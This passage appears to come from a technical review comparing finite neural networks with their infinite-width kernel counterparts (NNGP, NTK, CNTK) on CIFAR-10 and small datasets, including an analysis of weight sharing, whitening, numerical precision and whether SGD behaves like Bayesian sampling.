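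With the same averaging, the CNN-VEC overtakes the plain NNGP, by 0.6 or 4.6 points depending on the scaling. The CNN-GAP already led by about 2.5 points, and averaging raises its lead to 6 or 7.

Subtracting the network's output at the start of training from its output afterwards removes some of the randomness with less compute. This added more than 5 points to the FCN and about 1 point to the CNN-GAP. The CNN-VEC gained 4 points in the standard scaling but lost 2.6 in the NTK scaling.

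Large learning rates take the network out of the kernel regime. Gradient descent on a linear model diverges above a critical learning rate, which depends on the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. A real network can still train at somewhat higher rates. Work that the Google Brain team cites explains that the network moves from the sharply curved region of the loss where it started to a flatter one, and the fixed kernel no longer describes it. A large learning rate alone raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points for the FCN and CNN-GAP. For the CNN-VEC, it raised accuracy by more than 5 points in the standard scaling but gave no improvement in the NTK scaling.

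Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero during training, which gradually erases the random initial weights that define the kernel. This differs from diagonal regularisation of the NTK, which penalises the distance of the weights from their initial values. Weight decay alone added about half a point to the CNN-VEC's accuracy. Early stopping on top of weight decay added 10 points in the standard scaling and 15 in the NTK scaling, which put the network ahead of its NNGP.

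Neither weight decay nor early stopping seems to produce this gain by itself. In the NTK scaling, a CNN-VEC with early stopping and a large learning rate but no weight decay reached only 61.6%. In the same scaling, weight decay alone added 0.6 points and a large learning rate alone added nothing, but together they added 16 points. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* does not explain these interactions.

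The kernel cannot make the same gain by stopping early, because diagonal regularisation already has a similar effect. The team found that gradient descent on the kernel problem, stopped after a time t, behaves much like exact prediction with a regularisation constant proportional to 1/t. The NNGP scores in the table, apart from those with augmentation, use the constant that performed best on the validation images. This gives the kernels some advantage over the base networks, which had to fit their training images.

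### Why weight sharing disappears at infinite width

The CNN-VEC gained far more from leaving the kernel regime than the other architectures did. One likely reason is that its infinite version makes no use of weight sharing between positions, the defining feature of a convolutional network. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes* by comparing it with a locally connected network, in which each unit takes input from the same small patch but every position has its own weights.

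Take images with d positions, and write K_{a,a′}(x, x′) for the average, over all channels, of the activation at position a in image x times the activation at position a′ in image x′. In the next layer of a convolutional network, the weighted sums at these two positions have the covariance

C_{a,a′}(x, x′) = σ_b² + σ_w² × (average over β of K_{a+β,a′+β}(x, x′))

where β runs over the positions in the filter.

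Weight sharing affects only the covariance entries in which positions a and a′ differ. If a and a′ are the same, each network applies the same weights to images x and x′ there, so the covariance is the same with or without weight sharing. If they differ, the convolutional network applies one filter to both patches, which correlates their sums, while the locally connected network applies independent weights, so its covariance is zero.

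After the nonlinearity is applied, the new value of K_{a,a′}(x, x′) depends only on the covariance C_{a,a′}(x, x′) and the variances of the two sums, as in a fully connected network. These variances are same-position entries. The formula for C shifts both positions by the same β, so a same-position entry in one layer depends only on same-position entries in the layer below. The entries that record weight sharing therefore don't affect same-position entries at any depth.

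The last step is the output layer. A CNN-VEC has independent output weights at every position, so products between different positions average to zero and the kernel is

K_VEC(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d) Σ_a K_{a,a}(x, x′)

All the entries that could distinguish a convolutional network from a locally connected one have dropped out, and the two networks have exactly the same NNGP. In a CNN-GAP, by contrast, all positions in a channel use the same output weight, and the kernel keeps every pair of positions:

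K_GAP(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/d²) Σ_a Σ_a′ K_{a,a′}(x, x′)

As a small example, suppose an image is a row of four pixels and the network has one convolutional ReLU layer with filters one pixel wide, σ_w² = 2 and no bias. For non-negative pixel values, K_{a,a′}(x, x′) is then the product of the two pixels. Let x be (1, 0, 0, 0), a single dot, and let x′ be (0, 1, 0, 0), the same dot moved by one pixel. The flattened kernel is 0.5 between x and itself and 0 between x and x′, while the pooled kernel is 0.125 in both cases. With a CNN-VEC kernel of this kind, training on the original dot alone gives no information about the shifted one, whereas the CNN-GAP kernel gives the same prediction for both. With wider filters, the flattened kernel is above zero for the shifted pair, but it still depends on where things are in the image.

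Sharing weights helps a trained network because a filter that learns to detect an edge in one corner can then detect edges everywhere. In the infinite-width limit, for both the NNGP and the NTK, the filters do not respond to the labels, so there are no learned features to share.

Pooling greatly increases the computation the kernel requires. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so for each pair of images K_VEC needs 1,024 entries per layer and K_GAP needs about a million. For all 60,000 images, K_GAP requires a matrix with around 60 million rows, which took the Google Brain team about 1,200 GPU hours per kernel. Novak and colleagues considered the exact calculation impractical and proposed estimating the kernel from many random finite networks.

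### Do trained networks use weight sharing?

The theorem covers only the infinite limit. Novak and colleagues also trained finite networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the best of each type. Among CNN-VECs that fitted every training image, those trained with a small learning rate reached 66.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.1% for the NNGP. ReLU networks trained with a large learning rate reached 75.2%, or 82.4% when training could stop before they fitted the training set. With pooling, the network reached 85.2% and the NNGP 77.4%.

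Neither the locally connected nor the fully connected networks showed such a lead over their NNGP. Novak and colleagues therefore conjectured that large learning rates let the CNN-VEC exploit equivariance, the property that shifting an image shifts the hidden activations by the same amount. The evidence is indirect because it comes from comparing which architectures gained.

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* reports a more direct test of whether a network uses equivariance. If it does, it should tolerate shifted images better than an FCN, which has no built-in spatial structure. The team shifted the test images by a growing number of pixels and measured how fast accuracy fell. The wide CNN-VEC lost accuracy as fast as the FCN. A narrower CNN-VEC, with 128 channels and weight decay, lost accuracy much more slowly, and the CNN-GAP was the most robust. So a CNN-VEC can benefit from weight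 sharing, but apparently only when its training is far from the kernel regime.

Random crops move the object around in the frame, so a CNN-VEC trained on them can learn the tolerance to shifts that pooling builds in. With augmented images, the accuracy of the best finite CNN-VEC rose from 77.5% to 85.6%, within about a point of the CNN-GAP. Its NNGP rose only from 69.4% to 73.2%, with the weaker form of augmentation described above.

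### Whitening and rounding error

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of the variation between images. Whitening rescales the images so that every direction of variation counts about equally. ZCA whitening does this while changing the images as little as possible, so they still look like pictures. The Google Brain team used a regularised form, which divides the component of an image along a direction with variance D by √(D + εD̄), where D̄ is the average variance over all directions.

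Full whitening, with ε = 0, made both kernels and networks worse. With ε tuned, the effect depended on the architecture. The NNGP's accuracy rose by 1 point for the FCN, 3 for the CNN-VEC and more than 5 for the CNN-GAP. The finite CNN-GAP gained 3 to 5 points, the finite CNN-VEC gained less than 1, and the finite FCN lost accuracy. After whitening, the infinite CNN-GAP came within about 1.5 points of the better base network, so most of its deficit in the plain comparison came from how the images were preprocessed.

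A second technical problem affects the pooled kernel alone. The prediction formula inverts the kernel matrix, so it magnifies errors in directions where the matrix has very small eigenvalues. The team modelled the i-th largest eigenvalue as Cn/i^α, where C and α are constants for each kernel. The smallest of n eigenvalues is then Cn^(1−α). Rounding each entry with an error of size σ can shift an eigenvalue by about σ√(2n). The two are equal at

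n* = (C/(√2 σ))^(2/(2α−1))

for α above one half. Beyond this number of images, the smallest eigenvalues are mostly noise and may even be negative, which a valid kernel matrix never allows.

The formula is very sensitive to α. In single precision, where σ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, and with C = 0.02 as in the paper's illustration, n* is about 120,000 images if α is 1.5 and about 2,400 if α is 2. The eigenvalues of the CNN-GAP kernel fall quickly, and the team saw the kernel fail in single precision at around 10,000 images. The eigenvalues of the FCN and CNN-VEC kernels fall more slowly, and those kernels had no such problem. Double precision raises the limit to about 10 billion images. A larger diagonal constant also hides the rounding error, but it discards any useful information in the small eigenvalues.

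Poor conditioning also makes linearised CNN-GAPs hard to train. After more than 10 million training steps, they still fitted less than 90% of the training images, and their test accuracy was around 70%, well below both the ordinary network and the exact kernel. The linearised network therefore gives a poor estimate of the infinite CNN-GAP's performance.

### How the gap depends on depth

A year earlier, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) presented the first exact computation of a pooled convolutional kernel on the full dataset. It derived the NTK of convolutional networks (the CNTK) and gave an algorithm fast enough for CIFAR-10. The paper compared the kernel with finite networks of 1,024 channels, trained without batch normalisation, augmentation, dropout or weight decay, and reported their results at the best of three learning rates.

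| Depth | CNN-VEC, network (%) | CNN-VEC, CNTK (%) | CNN-GAP, network (%) | CNN-GAP, CNTK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.97 | 64.47 | 63.81 | 70.47 |
| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

Arora and colleagues report a gap of 5 to 6 points between networks and kernels. That figure describes the pooled networks of four or more layers, which lead their kernels by 5.0 to 7.0 points. The kernel beats the shallowest networks by 4 to 7 points. The CNN-VEC network overtakes its kernel between 6 and 11 layers and leads by 11 points at 21 layers.

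The kernels' accuracy hardly changes with depth. The CNTK of the CNN-VEC stays between 64% and 66% from 3 to 21 layers, while the network's accuracy rises by almost 16 points. The 2020 study used eight-layer networks, which are in the middle of this range, so its results for the CNN-VEC might have been different at another depth.

In the 2020 results, the accuracy of both the CNN-GAP and the FCN increased steadily with width in both scalings. This suggests a different reading from that of Arora and colleagues, who concluded that finite width has its benefits. If narrowness helped, the widest networks should have done worse. It seems more likely that ordinary training, even of quite wide networks, departs from the kernel regime in ways that help when the architecture has pooling.

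### Stronger kernels and stronger networks

In *Neural Kernels Without Tangents* (2020), Shankar, Fang and colleagues started from a better architecture. Their "Myrtle" networks consist only of 3 × 3 convolutions, ReLUs and 2 × 2 average pooling, which is spread through the network so that the grid shrinks in stages. The matching kernels are NNGPs. The researchers trained the networks with momentum, weight decay and a learning rate that dropped in steps, much closer to normal practice than the Google Brain team's base case.

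| CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Kernel | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Myrtle5, no whitening | 77.7 | 87.8 |
| Myrtle5 | 85.8 | 89.8 |
| Myrtle7 | 86.6 | 90.2 |
| Myrtle10 | 87.5 | 91.2 |

The ten-layer kernel is 3.7 points behind its network, a smaller gap than Arora and colleagues found, and at much higher accuracy. But the kernel still makes about 40% more mistakes than the network. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 newer and harder test images, the gap widens to 5.4 points, with the kernel at 74.5% and the network at 79.9%.

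Whitening matters even more here. It adds 8.1 points to the Myrtle5 kernel and 2.0 to the network, which narrows the gap between them from 10 points to 4. A trained network can adjust its first layers to the variation that matters in the images and a fixed kernel cannot, which probably explains most of the difference. The Google Brain team's networks had less freedom to adjust because they were trained with small learning rates, and in that study the finite CNN-GAP benefited from whitening almost as much as its kernel did.

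The highest kernel scores, 88.2% and 89.8% with mirror images added, come from a "Gaussian" version of the Myrtle10 kernel, in which Shankar and colleagues replaced the ReLU step with a Gaussian-shaped function of the angle between inputs. *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* points out that this kernel has no corresponding finite network, so its scores show what a fixed kernel can do but are weak evidence of how well the NNGP stands in for a trained network. The network reached 93.4% with mirror images, and 96.0% with more channels and further augmentation.

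One tuning step also used the test set. Before solving for the predictions, Shankar and colleagues subtracted from each training image's label a fraction t of its leave-one-out prediction (the prediction from all the other training images). They set t to 0.3 because this maximised test accuracy. The step added about 0.3 points to their best model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the same on CIFAR-10.1, which they had not used to choose t. It hardly changes the comparison, since this step and a modified form of whitening together account for about half a point in all the whitened kernel scores.

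The result was closer on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and as many images as CIFAR-10. The Gaussian Myrtle10 kernel scored 65.3% and the plain network 64.7%. The plain network was probably badly trained, since adding batch normalisation, which stabilises training, raised its score to 70.3%. With mirror images added, this network reached 74.7% and the kernel 68.2%.

### Whether kernel scores rank architectures correctly

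A kernel that is less accurate than its network could still be useful if it ranked architectures correctly, since computing a small kernel can take less computation than training many networks. Shankar and colleagues report that a network's accuracy strongly predicts its kernel's accuracy. The three Myrtle depths do have the same accuracy ranking for networks and kernels, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. But two rankings of three items agree by chance one time in six, and the Myrtle5 and Myrtle7 networks differ by 0.4 points, while the standard error of a single score is about 0.3.

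Arora and colleagues suggest using small kernels to choose between architectures before any training. They computed the CNTK with only 2,000 training images, which takes about 600 times fewer entries among the training images than the full set. These kernels scored 41 to 52%, but they ranked the architectures much as the full kernels did. Arora and colleagues describe the small kernels' scores as highly correlated with the networks' scores too.

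Most of that correlation comes from pooling. At every depth, the networks with pooling are more accurate than those without, and the same is true of both the full and the 2,000-image kernels. Among networks of the same design but different depths, kernel accuracy predicts network accuracy much less well. The rank correlation between the full kernels and the networks is 0.6 across the five pooled depths and −0.1 across the five CNN-VEC depths (1 means identical order, 0 no relation). The most accurate CNN-VEC has 21 layers, but its full kernel is the least accurate of the five and its 2,000-image kernel is fourth.

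Pooling's advantage in the kernels can also disappear in trained networks, once training moves far enough from the kernel regime. With cross-entropy loss, augmentation, weight decay and the NTK scaling, the best CNN-VEC in the 2020 study reached 88.8% and the best CNN-GAP 88.3%. These trained networks don't show the large difference found between their kernels, where the best NNGP for the CNN-GAP is 11.6 points ahead of the best NNGP for the CNN-VEC.

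## Convolutional networks on 10 to 1,280 images

Pooled convolutional networks are more accurate than their kernels when trained on all of CIFAR-10, but kernels have better prospects on very small training sets. With a few hundred images, the linear algebra is trivial, there are few settings to tune, and no random starting weights add noise to the predictions. Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* and tested it with the CNTK.

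### The CNTK and ResNet-34

The team drew equal numbers of images at random from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, trained a kernel and a network on them, and tested both on all 10,000 test images. The number of training images n doubled repeatedly from 10, or one per class, to 1,280. The kernels had 5 to 14 convolutional layers followed by global average pooling. The network was ResNet-34, which has 34 layers and residual connections. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over 20 repeats for the 14-layer kernel and the network.

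| n | 14-layer CNTK (%) | ResNet-34 (%) | Kernel's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.33 ± 2.43 | 14.59 ± 1.99 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 18.79 ± 2.13 | 17.50 ± 2.47 | 1.29 |
| 40 | 21.34 ± 1.91 | 19.52 ± 1.39 | 1.82 |
| 80 | 25.48 ± 1.91 | 23.32 ± 1.61 | 2.16 |
| 160 | 30.48 ± 1.17 | 28.30 ± 1.38 | 2.18 |
| 320 | 36.57 ± 0.88 | 33.15 ± 1.20 | 3.42 |
| 640 | 42.63 ± 0.68 | 41.66 ± 1.09 | 0.97 |
| 1,280 | 48.86 ± 0.68 | 49.14 ± 1.31 | −0.28 |

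The kernel's lead is larger than both models' standard deviations only at 80, 160 and 320 images. At the other sizes, a single small dataset could easily give the opposite result. The averages are more certain, because the standard error of a mean over 20 repeats is less than a quarter of the standard deviation. If the two models' results are independent, the kernel leads by about ten standard errors at 320 images but only about one at 10, and the network leads by less than one at 1,280. So the kernel was more accurate on average from about 40 to 640 images, and the two were tied at 1,280.

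The lead is also modest in terms of data. ResNet-34 gained 8.5 points between 320 and 640 images, and at that rate it would have needed about 420 images to match the kernel's result with 320.

The number of training images the network needs to catch up with the kernel depends on the kernel's depth. The 14-layer kernel was the most accurate of the four depths at every training set size, but its lead over the 5-layer kernel was only 0.25 points at 10 images, compared with 1.65 at 1,280. The 5-layer kernel was already 0.4 points behind ResNet-34 at 640 images.

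Arora and colleagues suggest that the NTK does well on small datasets because its output varies less than a trained network's. The spread of the accuracies only partly supports this. The kernel's standard deviation is smaller than the network's from 160 images upward, but larger at 10, 40 and 80 images. Averaging the outputs of several ResNets would have tested the idea directly.

### What this comparison tests

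The kernel in the table is an NTK, not an NNGP. On the full dataset, the two kernels scored within a few points of each other for the same architecture, so an NNGP of this design would probably have scored about the same here.

ResNet-34 has more than twice as many layers as the deepest of these kernels, and it has residual connections, which they lack, so it is not the finite version of any of them. The experiment therefore tests whether a CNTK or a popular network works better with 320 labelled images. It gives little information about whether a network behaves like its own infinite-width limit.

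The same paper does compare the NTK with the networks it comes from, but on 90 small tabular datasets from the UCI repository rather than on images. The networks were fully connected, with 512 units per layer and NTK scaling. The two methods' accuracies were within 5 points of each other on every dataset. The kernel was more accurate on 52 datasets and less accurate on 25.

Arora and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 with its default settings, which were not chosen for small datasets: a learning rate of 0.1, weight decay of 0.0005 and 160 passes through the data. The batch size was 160, or n if that was smaller. With 160 images or fewer, each pass is a single gradient step, so the network took 160 steps. With 1,280 images it took 1,280, and the same settings on the full CIFAR-10 training set would give about 50,000. Above 160 images, doubling the data also doubled the number of steps, so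 some of ResNet-34's rapid improvement between 320 and 1,280 images may come from the extra steps.

The accuracy reported for each run is the network's best test accuracy at any point in training. This favours the network, because nobody could pick that point in practice without the test labels.

Arora and colleagues also used the CNTK to classify photographs from the layer activations of a network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. The task was to recognise objects in a different set of photographs from 20 to 160 training examples per class, of which 1 to 8 showed the object. The CNTK's average precision was about 1 point higher than the usual linear classifier's when the inputs came from the network's last block of layers, and 2 to 4 points higher with inputs from the middle blocks. The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of classifier.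 With eight positive examples, the linear classifier scored 79.6 on the last block's activations and 25.3 on those of a middle block.

### The same architecture with and without batch normalisation

Shankar and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with their Myrtle kernels, which are NNGPs, and with a finite network of the same five-layer design. They drew 20 random subsets at each n, as before, and took the CNTK scores from the earlier paper. The appendix gives these mean accuracies:

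| n | CNTK (%) | Myrtle5 kernel (%) | Myrtle5 network (%) | Myrtle5 network, batch norm (%) | Myrtle10-Gaussian kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.33 | 17.22 | 11.29 | 19.60 | 19.15 |
| 20 | 18.79 | 22.16 | 11.83 | 22.82 | 21.65 |
| 40 | 21.34 | 26.74 | 12.16 | 27.53 | 27.20 |
| 80 | 25.48 | 32.56 | 18.96 | 33.58 | 34.22 |
| 160 | 30.48 | 38.61 | 20.36 | 39.96 | 41.89 |
| 320 | 36.57 | 46.03 | 34.79 | 46.96 | 50.06 |
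| 640 | 42.63 | 53.45 | 43.36 | 56.03 | 57.60 |
| 1,280 | 48.86 | 60.46 | 53.27 | 61.94 | 64.40 |

The Myrtle5 kernel is more accurate than the CNTK at every training set size, by 2 points at 10 images and almost 12 at 1,280. The gap may come from preprocessing and architecture rather than from an advantage of NNGPs over NTKs on small datasets. Shankar and colleagues whitened their images, whereas Arora and colleagues mention only rescaling the kernel. Whitening alone raised the Myrtle5 kernel's accuracy by 8 points on the full dataset. The Myrtle design also pools in stages instead of once at the end.

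The plain Myrtle5 network did much worse than its matching kernel at all eight training-set sizes. With up to 40 images, it was less accurate than a linear classifier, which scored 12.9 to 14.7%. It was less accurate than the CNTK with up to 320 images and more accurate with 640 or more. Shankar and colleagues suspected a training problem, and adding batch normalisation raised the network's accuracy by 8 to 20 points. The network with batch normalisation beat the matching kernel at every size, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, and the CNTK by much more.

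The training settings in the appendix may explain why the plain network failed. All the Myrtle5 runs on CIFAR-10 made 60 passes through the data in batches of 128, starting with a learning rate of 0.1. If that includes the runs on subsets, a network with 80 training images took only 60 gradient steps, and its learning rate dropped tenfold after the first 15.

Batch normalisation affected accuracy much more than the choice between a kernel and a network. At 160 images it raised the network's accuracy from 20% to 40%, while the largest gap between the CNTK and ResNet-34 was 3.4 points. On small datasets, the infinite-width kernel looks far better than its finite version if the network is run without batch normalisation, but slightly worse if the network is run with it. The sign of the gap at small n therefore depends on how well the network is trained, and a kernel outperforming one network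 is weak evidence about networks in general.

With batch normalisation, the network is no longer simply a finite-width version of the Myrtle5 kernel, which has no counterpart to this step. Their close agreement, never more than 2.6 points apart, could therefore partly be a coincidence.

According to the paper's abstract, properly tuned networks outperform both kinds of kernel, but the appendix has an exception. The ten-layer Gaussian kernel is ahead of the five-layer batch-normalised network from 80 images onward, by up to 3 points. The table has no ten-layer network, which might well have done better than the five-layer one.

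Poor tuning can also weaken a rival kernel. On the 90 UCI datasets, Arora and colleagues found that the NTK averaged 82.0% accuracy and a Gaussian kernel, a standard choice not derived from neural networks, averaged 81.0%. Shankar and colleagues repeated the test but chose each kernel's settings by averaging over four splits of the data instead of using one. The NTK then reached 83.2% and the Gaussian kernel 83.4%.

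### Networks tuned for small datasets

*A Close Look at Deep Learning with Small Data* (Brigato and Iocchi, 2020) returned to the original subset sizes, without whitening or augmentation. Its best network, an ordinary CNN with four convolutional layers and a flattened output, was trained with Adam and heavy dropout. It beat the CNTK at every n by about 3 to 5 points, with the smallest lead at 20 images and the largest at 160. A 20-layer ResNet did worse than the CNTK, as ResNet-34 had for Arora and colleagues. The kernel's earlier win on these subsets therefore came from the choice of network it was compared with.

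Brigato and Iocchi conclude that simpler networks do better when data are scarce, but their results support this less clearly than they suggest. The largest of their three plain CNNs was generally the most accurate, and it had about 400,000 weights, compared with 270,000 for the ResNet. The plain CNNs and the ResNet also differ in design and training recipe, and either difference could explain the result. Brigato and Iocchi reported each run's best test accuracy during training, so the 3 to 5 points are somewhat biased in the network's favor.

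Later work shows how much a ResNet gains from tuning. In *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021), Brigato, Barz and colleagues trained a 16-layer wide ResNet (a residual network with extra channels) on 500 CIFAR-10 images, augmented with small random shifts and mirroring. They tested it on ciFAIR-10, which replaces the 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images that duplicate a training image. The network reached about 46% accuracy with typical default settings, and 58.2% after a search over 250 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size. On average across the benchmark's six datasets, the tuned network beat seven of eight methods designed for small datasets.

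The best settings were far from the defaults. *Image Classification with Small Datasets* (2022), a follow-up, lists a batch size of 10, a learning rate of 0.0046 and weight decay of 0.0053. The learning rate is about a twentieth of what Arora and colleagues used for ResNet-34, and the weight decay is about ten times theirs. The best settings were also close to ones that made training diverge, so they are easy to miss.

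Tuning on so little data is unreliable. In *No Data Augmentation?*, Brigato and Mougiakakou (2023) trained a narrow 16-layer ResNet with 100 combinations of settings on the same benchmark. The best combination reached 59.8% on the test set, but the one chosen using the small validation set reached only 53.3%. A kernel has an advantage here because it has few settings to tune.

Brigato and Mougiakakou chose settings with a rule instead of a validation set. Among the settings that let the network fit every training image, they picked the one whose weights had the smallest total size after the first pass through the data. They then widened the network by a factor of 22 and trained it for 75,000 steps instead of 25,000, to match the number of steps normally used on all of CIFAR-10. They warn that using the usual number of passes on a small dataset leaves a network under-trained, and the step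 counts above suggest this happened to ResNet-34 and the plain Myrtle5 network. Their final accuracy was 66.5%, which may be slightly optimistic because they developed the rule by looking at test losses on the same benchmark.

None of the kernel experiments used exactly 500 images, but interpolating between 320 and 640 gives a rough comparison:

| Model, 500 training images | Augmentation | Accuracy (%) |
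|---|---|---|
| CNTK, 14 layers | None | about 40 |
| Myrtle5 kernel | None | about 51 |
| Myrtle5 network, batch norm | None | about 53 |
| Myrtle10-Gaussian kernel | None | about 55 |
| Wide ResNet, default settings | Shifts, mirror images | about 46 |
| Wide ResNet, tuned | Shifts, mirror images | 58.2 |
| Wider ResNet, tuned, longer training | Shifts, mirror images | 66.5 |

The different test set should hardly matter, because a random 1% of the training images includes very few duplicated images. Augmentation matters more. When Brigato and Iocchi added the same kind of shifts and mirror images with 400 and 800 training images, their CNN gained 3 to 4.5 points and their ResNet 6.6 to 8.4. Gains of this size are enough to account for the 58.2% network's 3-point lead over the best kernel, but probably not for the 66.5% network's 11-point lead.

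The kernels could have used augmentation too. On the full dataset, extra copies of each image make the kernel matrix too large, but 500 images with 50 altered copies each would need only 25,000 rows, half as many as the original CIFAR-10 training set. Augmenting the kernel's data this way would make the comparison fairer and might close a good part of the remaining gap.

In these results, tuning the network greatly changes how many images it needs to overtake a kernel. The CNTK beats a ResNet-34 with default settings until between 640 and 1,280 images, but it trails a small CNN with dropout from 10 images onward. The best kernel, the Myrtle10-Gaussian, beats a default wide ResNet at 500 images but trails a well-tuned one.

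### Distance from the starting weights

There is still a theoretical reason to expect networks and kernels to be closer on small datasets. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) compared networks with their own linearised versions, which are kernel methods that use the NTK at the network's actual width. This is a matched comparison, unlike that of ResNet-34 with the CNTK. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, with training sets from around 1,000 images to more than 10,000, the convolutional networks were more accurate than their linearised versions, but mostly on the larger training sets.

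They also found that the weights moved farther during training as n grew. With few images, a network can fit the training data with weights close to their initial values, where the linear approximation is accurate. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest this is why Arora and colleagues found only small gaps between networks and the NTK.

The distance depends on the learning rate and weight decay as well as the number of images. Brigato and Mougiakakou found that, among the wide ResNets that fitted all 500 images, the most accurate had the largest product of learning rate and weight decay. Their weights shrank quickly in the first passes over the data, and their test accuracy fluctuated until late in training. These networks move well away from their starting weights even with 50 images per class, so a linear approximation around those weights is unlikely to describe them. If so, the small-n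 argument for the kernel holds only when the product is smaller, and networks trained that way were less accurate on this benchmark.

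## Replacing training by Bayesian averaging, and finite width by infinite

The NNGP replaces gradient training with Bayesian averaging and finite width with infinite width, and researchers have studied these two substitutions largely separately. One line of work compares the individual predictions of gradient training and Bayesian sampling. Another lets the width N and the number of training images n grow together, so that the NNGP's assumption of unlimited width no longer holds.

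### How often training reaches each labelling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Bayesian sampling by counting functions. They fixed a training set and a 100-image test set and used only two classes, so a network's predictions on the test set form a string of 100 zeros and ones. They treated each string as one function. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a large enough network can produce any of them while labelling every training image correctly.

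A string's training probability is the chance that a network produces it after training. To estimate it, the team drew random starting weights, trained the network until the end of the first pass in which it labelled all the training images correctly, and recorded the string. They repeated this 10,000 to a million times.

Each string also has a Bayesian probability, the chance that a network with random weights produces it, given that the network labels the training images correctly. Almost no random networks fit all 10,000 training images, so the team used the NNGP instead of sampling networks. They set the targets to 1 and −1 and the noise constant s² to 0.002. They drew the outputs on all 100 test images jointly from the posterior, turned positive outputs into ones and the rest into zeros, and counted how often each string appeared.

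Each draw from the posterior is treated as one network, so the comparison removes the advantage that the NNGP's posterior mean gets from averaging over many networks.

The table covers experiments in which both probabilities came from direct sampling. A string is "shared" if both methods produced it at least once.

| Network and task | n | Error, trained networks (%) | Error, NNGP draws (%) | Trained networks' probability on shared strings (%) | NNGP's probability on shared strings (%) |
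|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, odd or even digits | 10,000 | 1.88 | 1.61 | 97.7 | 99.96 |
| CNN with max pooling, two groups of clothing | 10,000 | 2.01 | 2.00 | over 99 | over 99 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), film reviews | 45,000 | 5.22 | 5.04 | 77.0 | 54.1 |
| FCN, odd or even digits, 20% of training labels randomised | 10,000 | 13.4 | 5.80 | 24.3 | 99.3 |

The main experiment, in the first row, used two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and a million samples from each method. The same few tens of strings held 90% of the probability under both methods. Their training and Bayesian probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average string has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

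This agreement is less surprising than the number 2¹⁰⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different images are almost independent, so the probability of a string is close to a product of 100 separate probabilities. Most digits are easy, and both methods nearly always get them right. Suppose only two images are doubtful, with error probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Then only four strings are likely, with probabilities 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. Five doubtful images would give 32 strings, about the number that held most of the probability in the experiment. The result therefore means that trained networks and the NNGP tend to misclassify the same few images, at similar rates. Matching these rates image by image is still a much stricter test than equal accuracy.

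The NTK is a useful control because its average error on the same digits was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the NNGP. Yet the strings it produced in ten million draws accounted for only 65.8% of SGD's probability and 77.5% of the NNGP's, so counting strings can distinguish models with nearly the same error. Oddly, the NNGP matched SGD better than the NTK did, even though the NTK is the kernel derived from gradient descent. The NTK put much of its probability on a single string with two errors. Mingard and colleagues suggest that its infinitely small learning rate may be responsible, but do not settle the question.

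### Where the agreement breaks down

The approximation fails most clearly when labels are noisy. When the team randomised 20% of the training labels, the networks' error was more than twice the NNGP's. Training still found nearly all the strings to which the NNGP assigned high probability, but about three quarters of the runs produced other strings.

Mingard and colleagues explain both the agreement and this failure in terms of basins of attraction. A function's Bayesian probability is the share of weight space that produces it, and its training probability is the share of starting points from which gradient descent reaches it. If the shares of weight space differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, gradient descent should reach the functions with the largest shares most often, whatever the details of the optimiser. Noisy labels shrink these differences, so the optimiser's biases matter more.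 The argument is heuristic, but it correctly predicts that the correlation weakens as the labels get noisier.

The results for different training-set sizes are harder to interpret. With 1,000 digits, strings in the NNGP sample accounted for only about 40% of the probability of the strings found by Adagrad, a variant of SGD. With 5,000 or 10,000 digits, they accounted for nearly all of it. Agreement improved as n grew, although in theory the NNGP should describe a network of fixed width best when n is small. Limited sampling probably explains much of this. With fewer digits the error is higher, so the probability spreads over many more strings, and even two finite samples from the same distribution would share fewer of them. The same caveat applies to the LSTM, for which the team had only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 NNGP draws, but not to the noisy labels, where the error rates themselves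 differ greatly.

The choice of optimiser and batch size also matters more than the strong correlations suggest. With cross-entropy loss and 10,000 digits, the error of the same fully connected network ranged from 1.02% (RMSprop, batches of 128) to 2.67% (Adam, batches of 512). The NNGP has no counterpart to these settings, so it makes one prediction for all of them. Mingard and colleagues call the differences second-order, which is fair on a logarithmic scale that spans 30 orders of magnitude, but an error 2.6 times as high would matter to anyone choosing a model.

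The cross-entropy experiments also depend on an approximation. They require the probability that the NNGP's outputs have the right sign on every image, which has no formula. The team estimated it with expectation propagation, which replaces the true distribution of the outputs with a normal one fitted to it. A string's Bayesian probability is then the estimated probability of its labels on the training and test images together, divided by that of the training labels alone.

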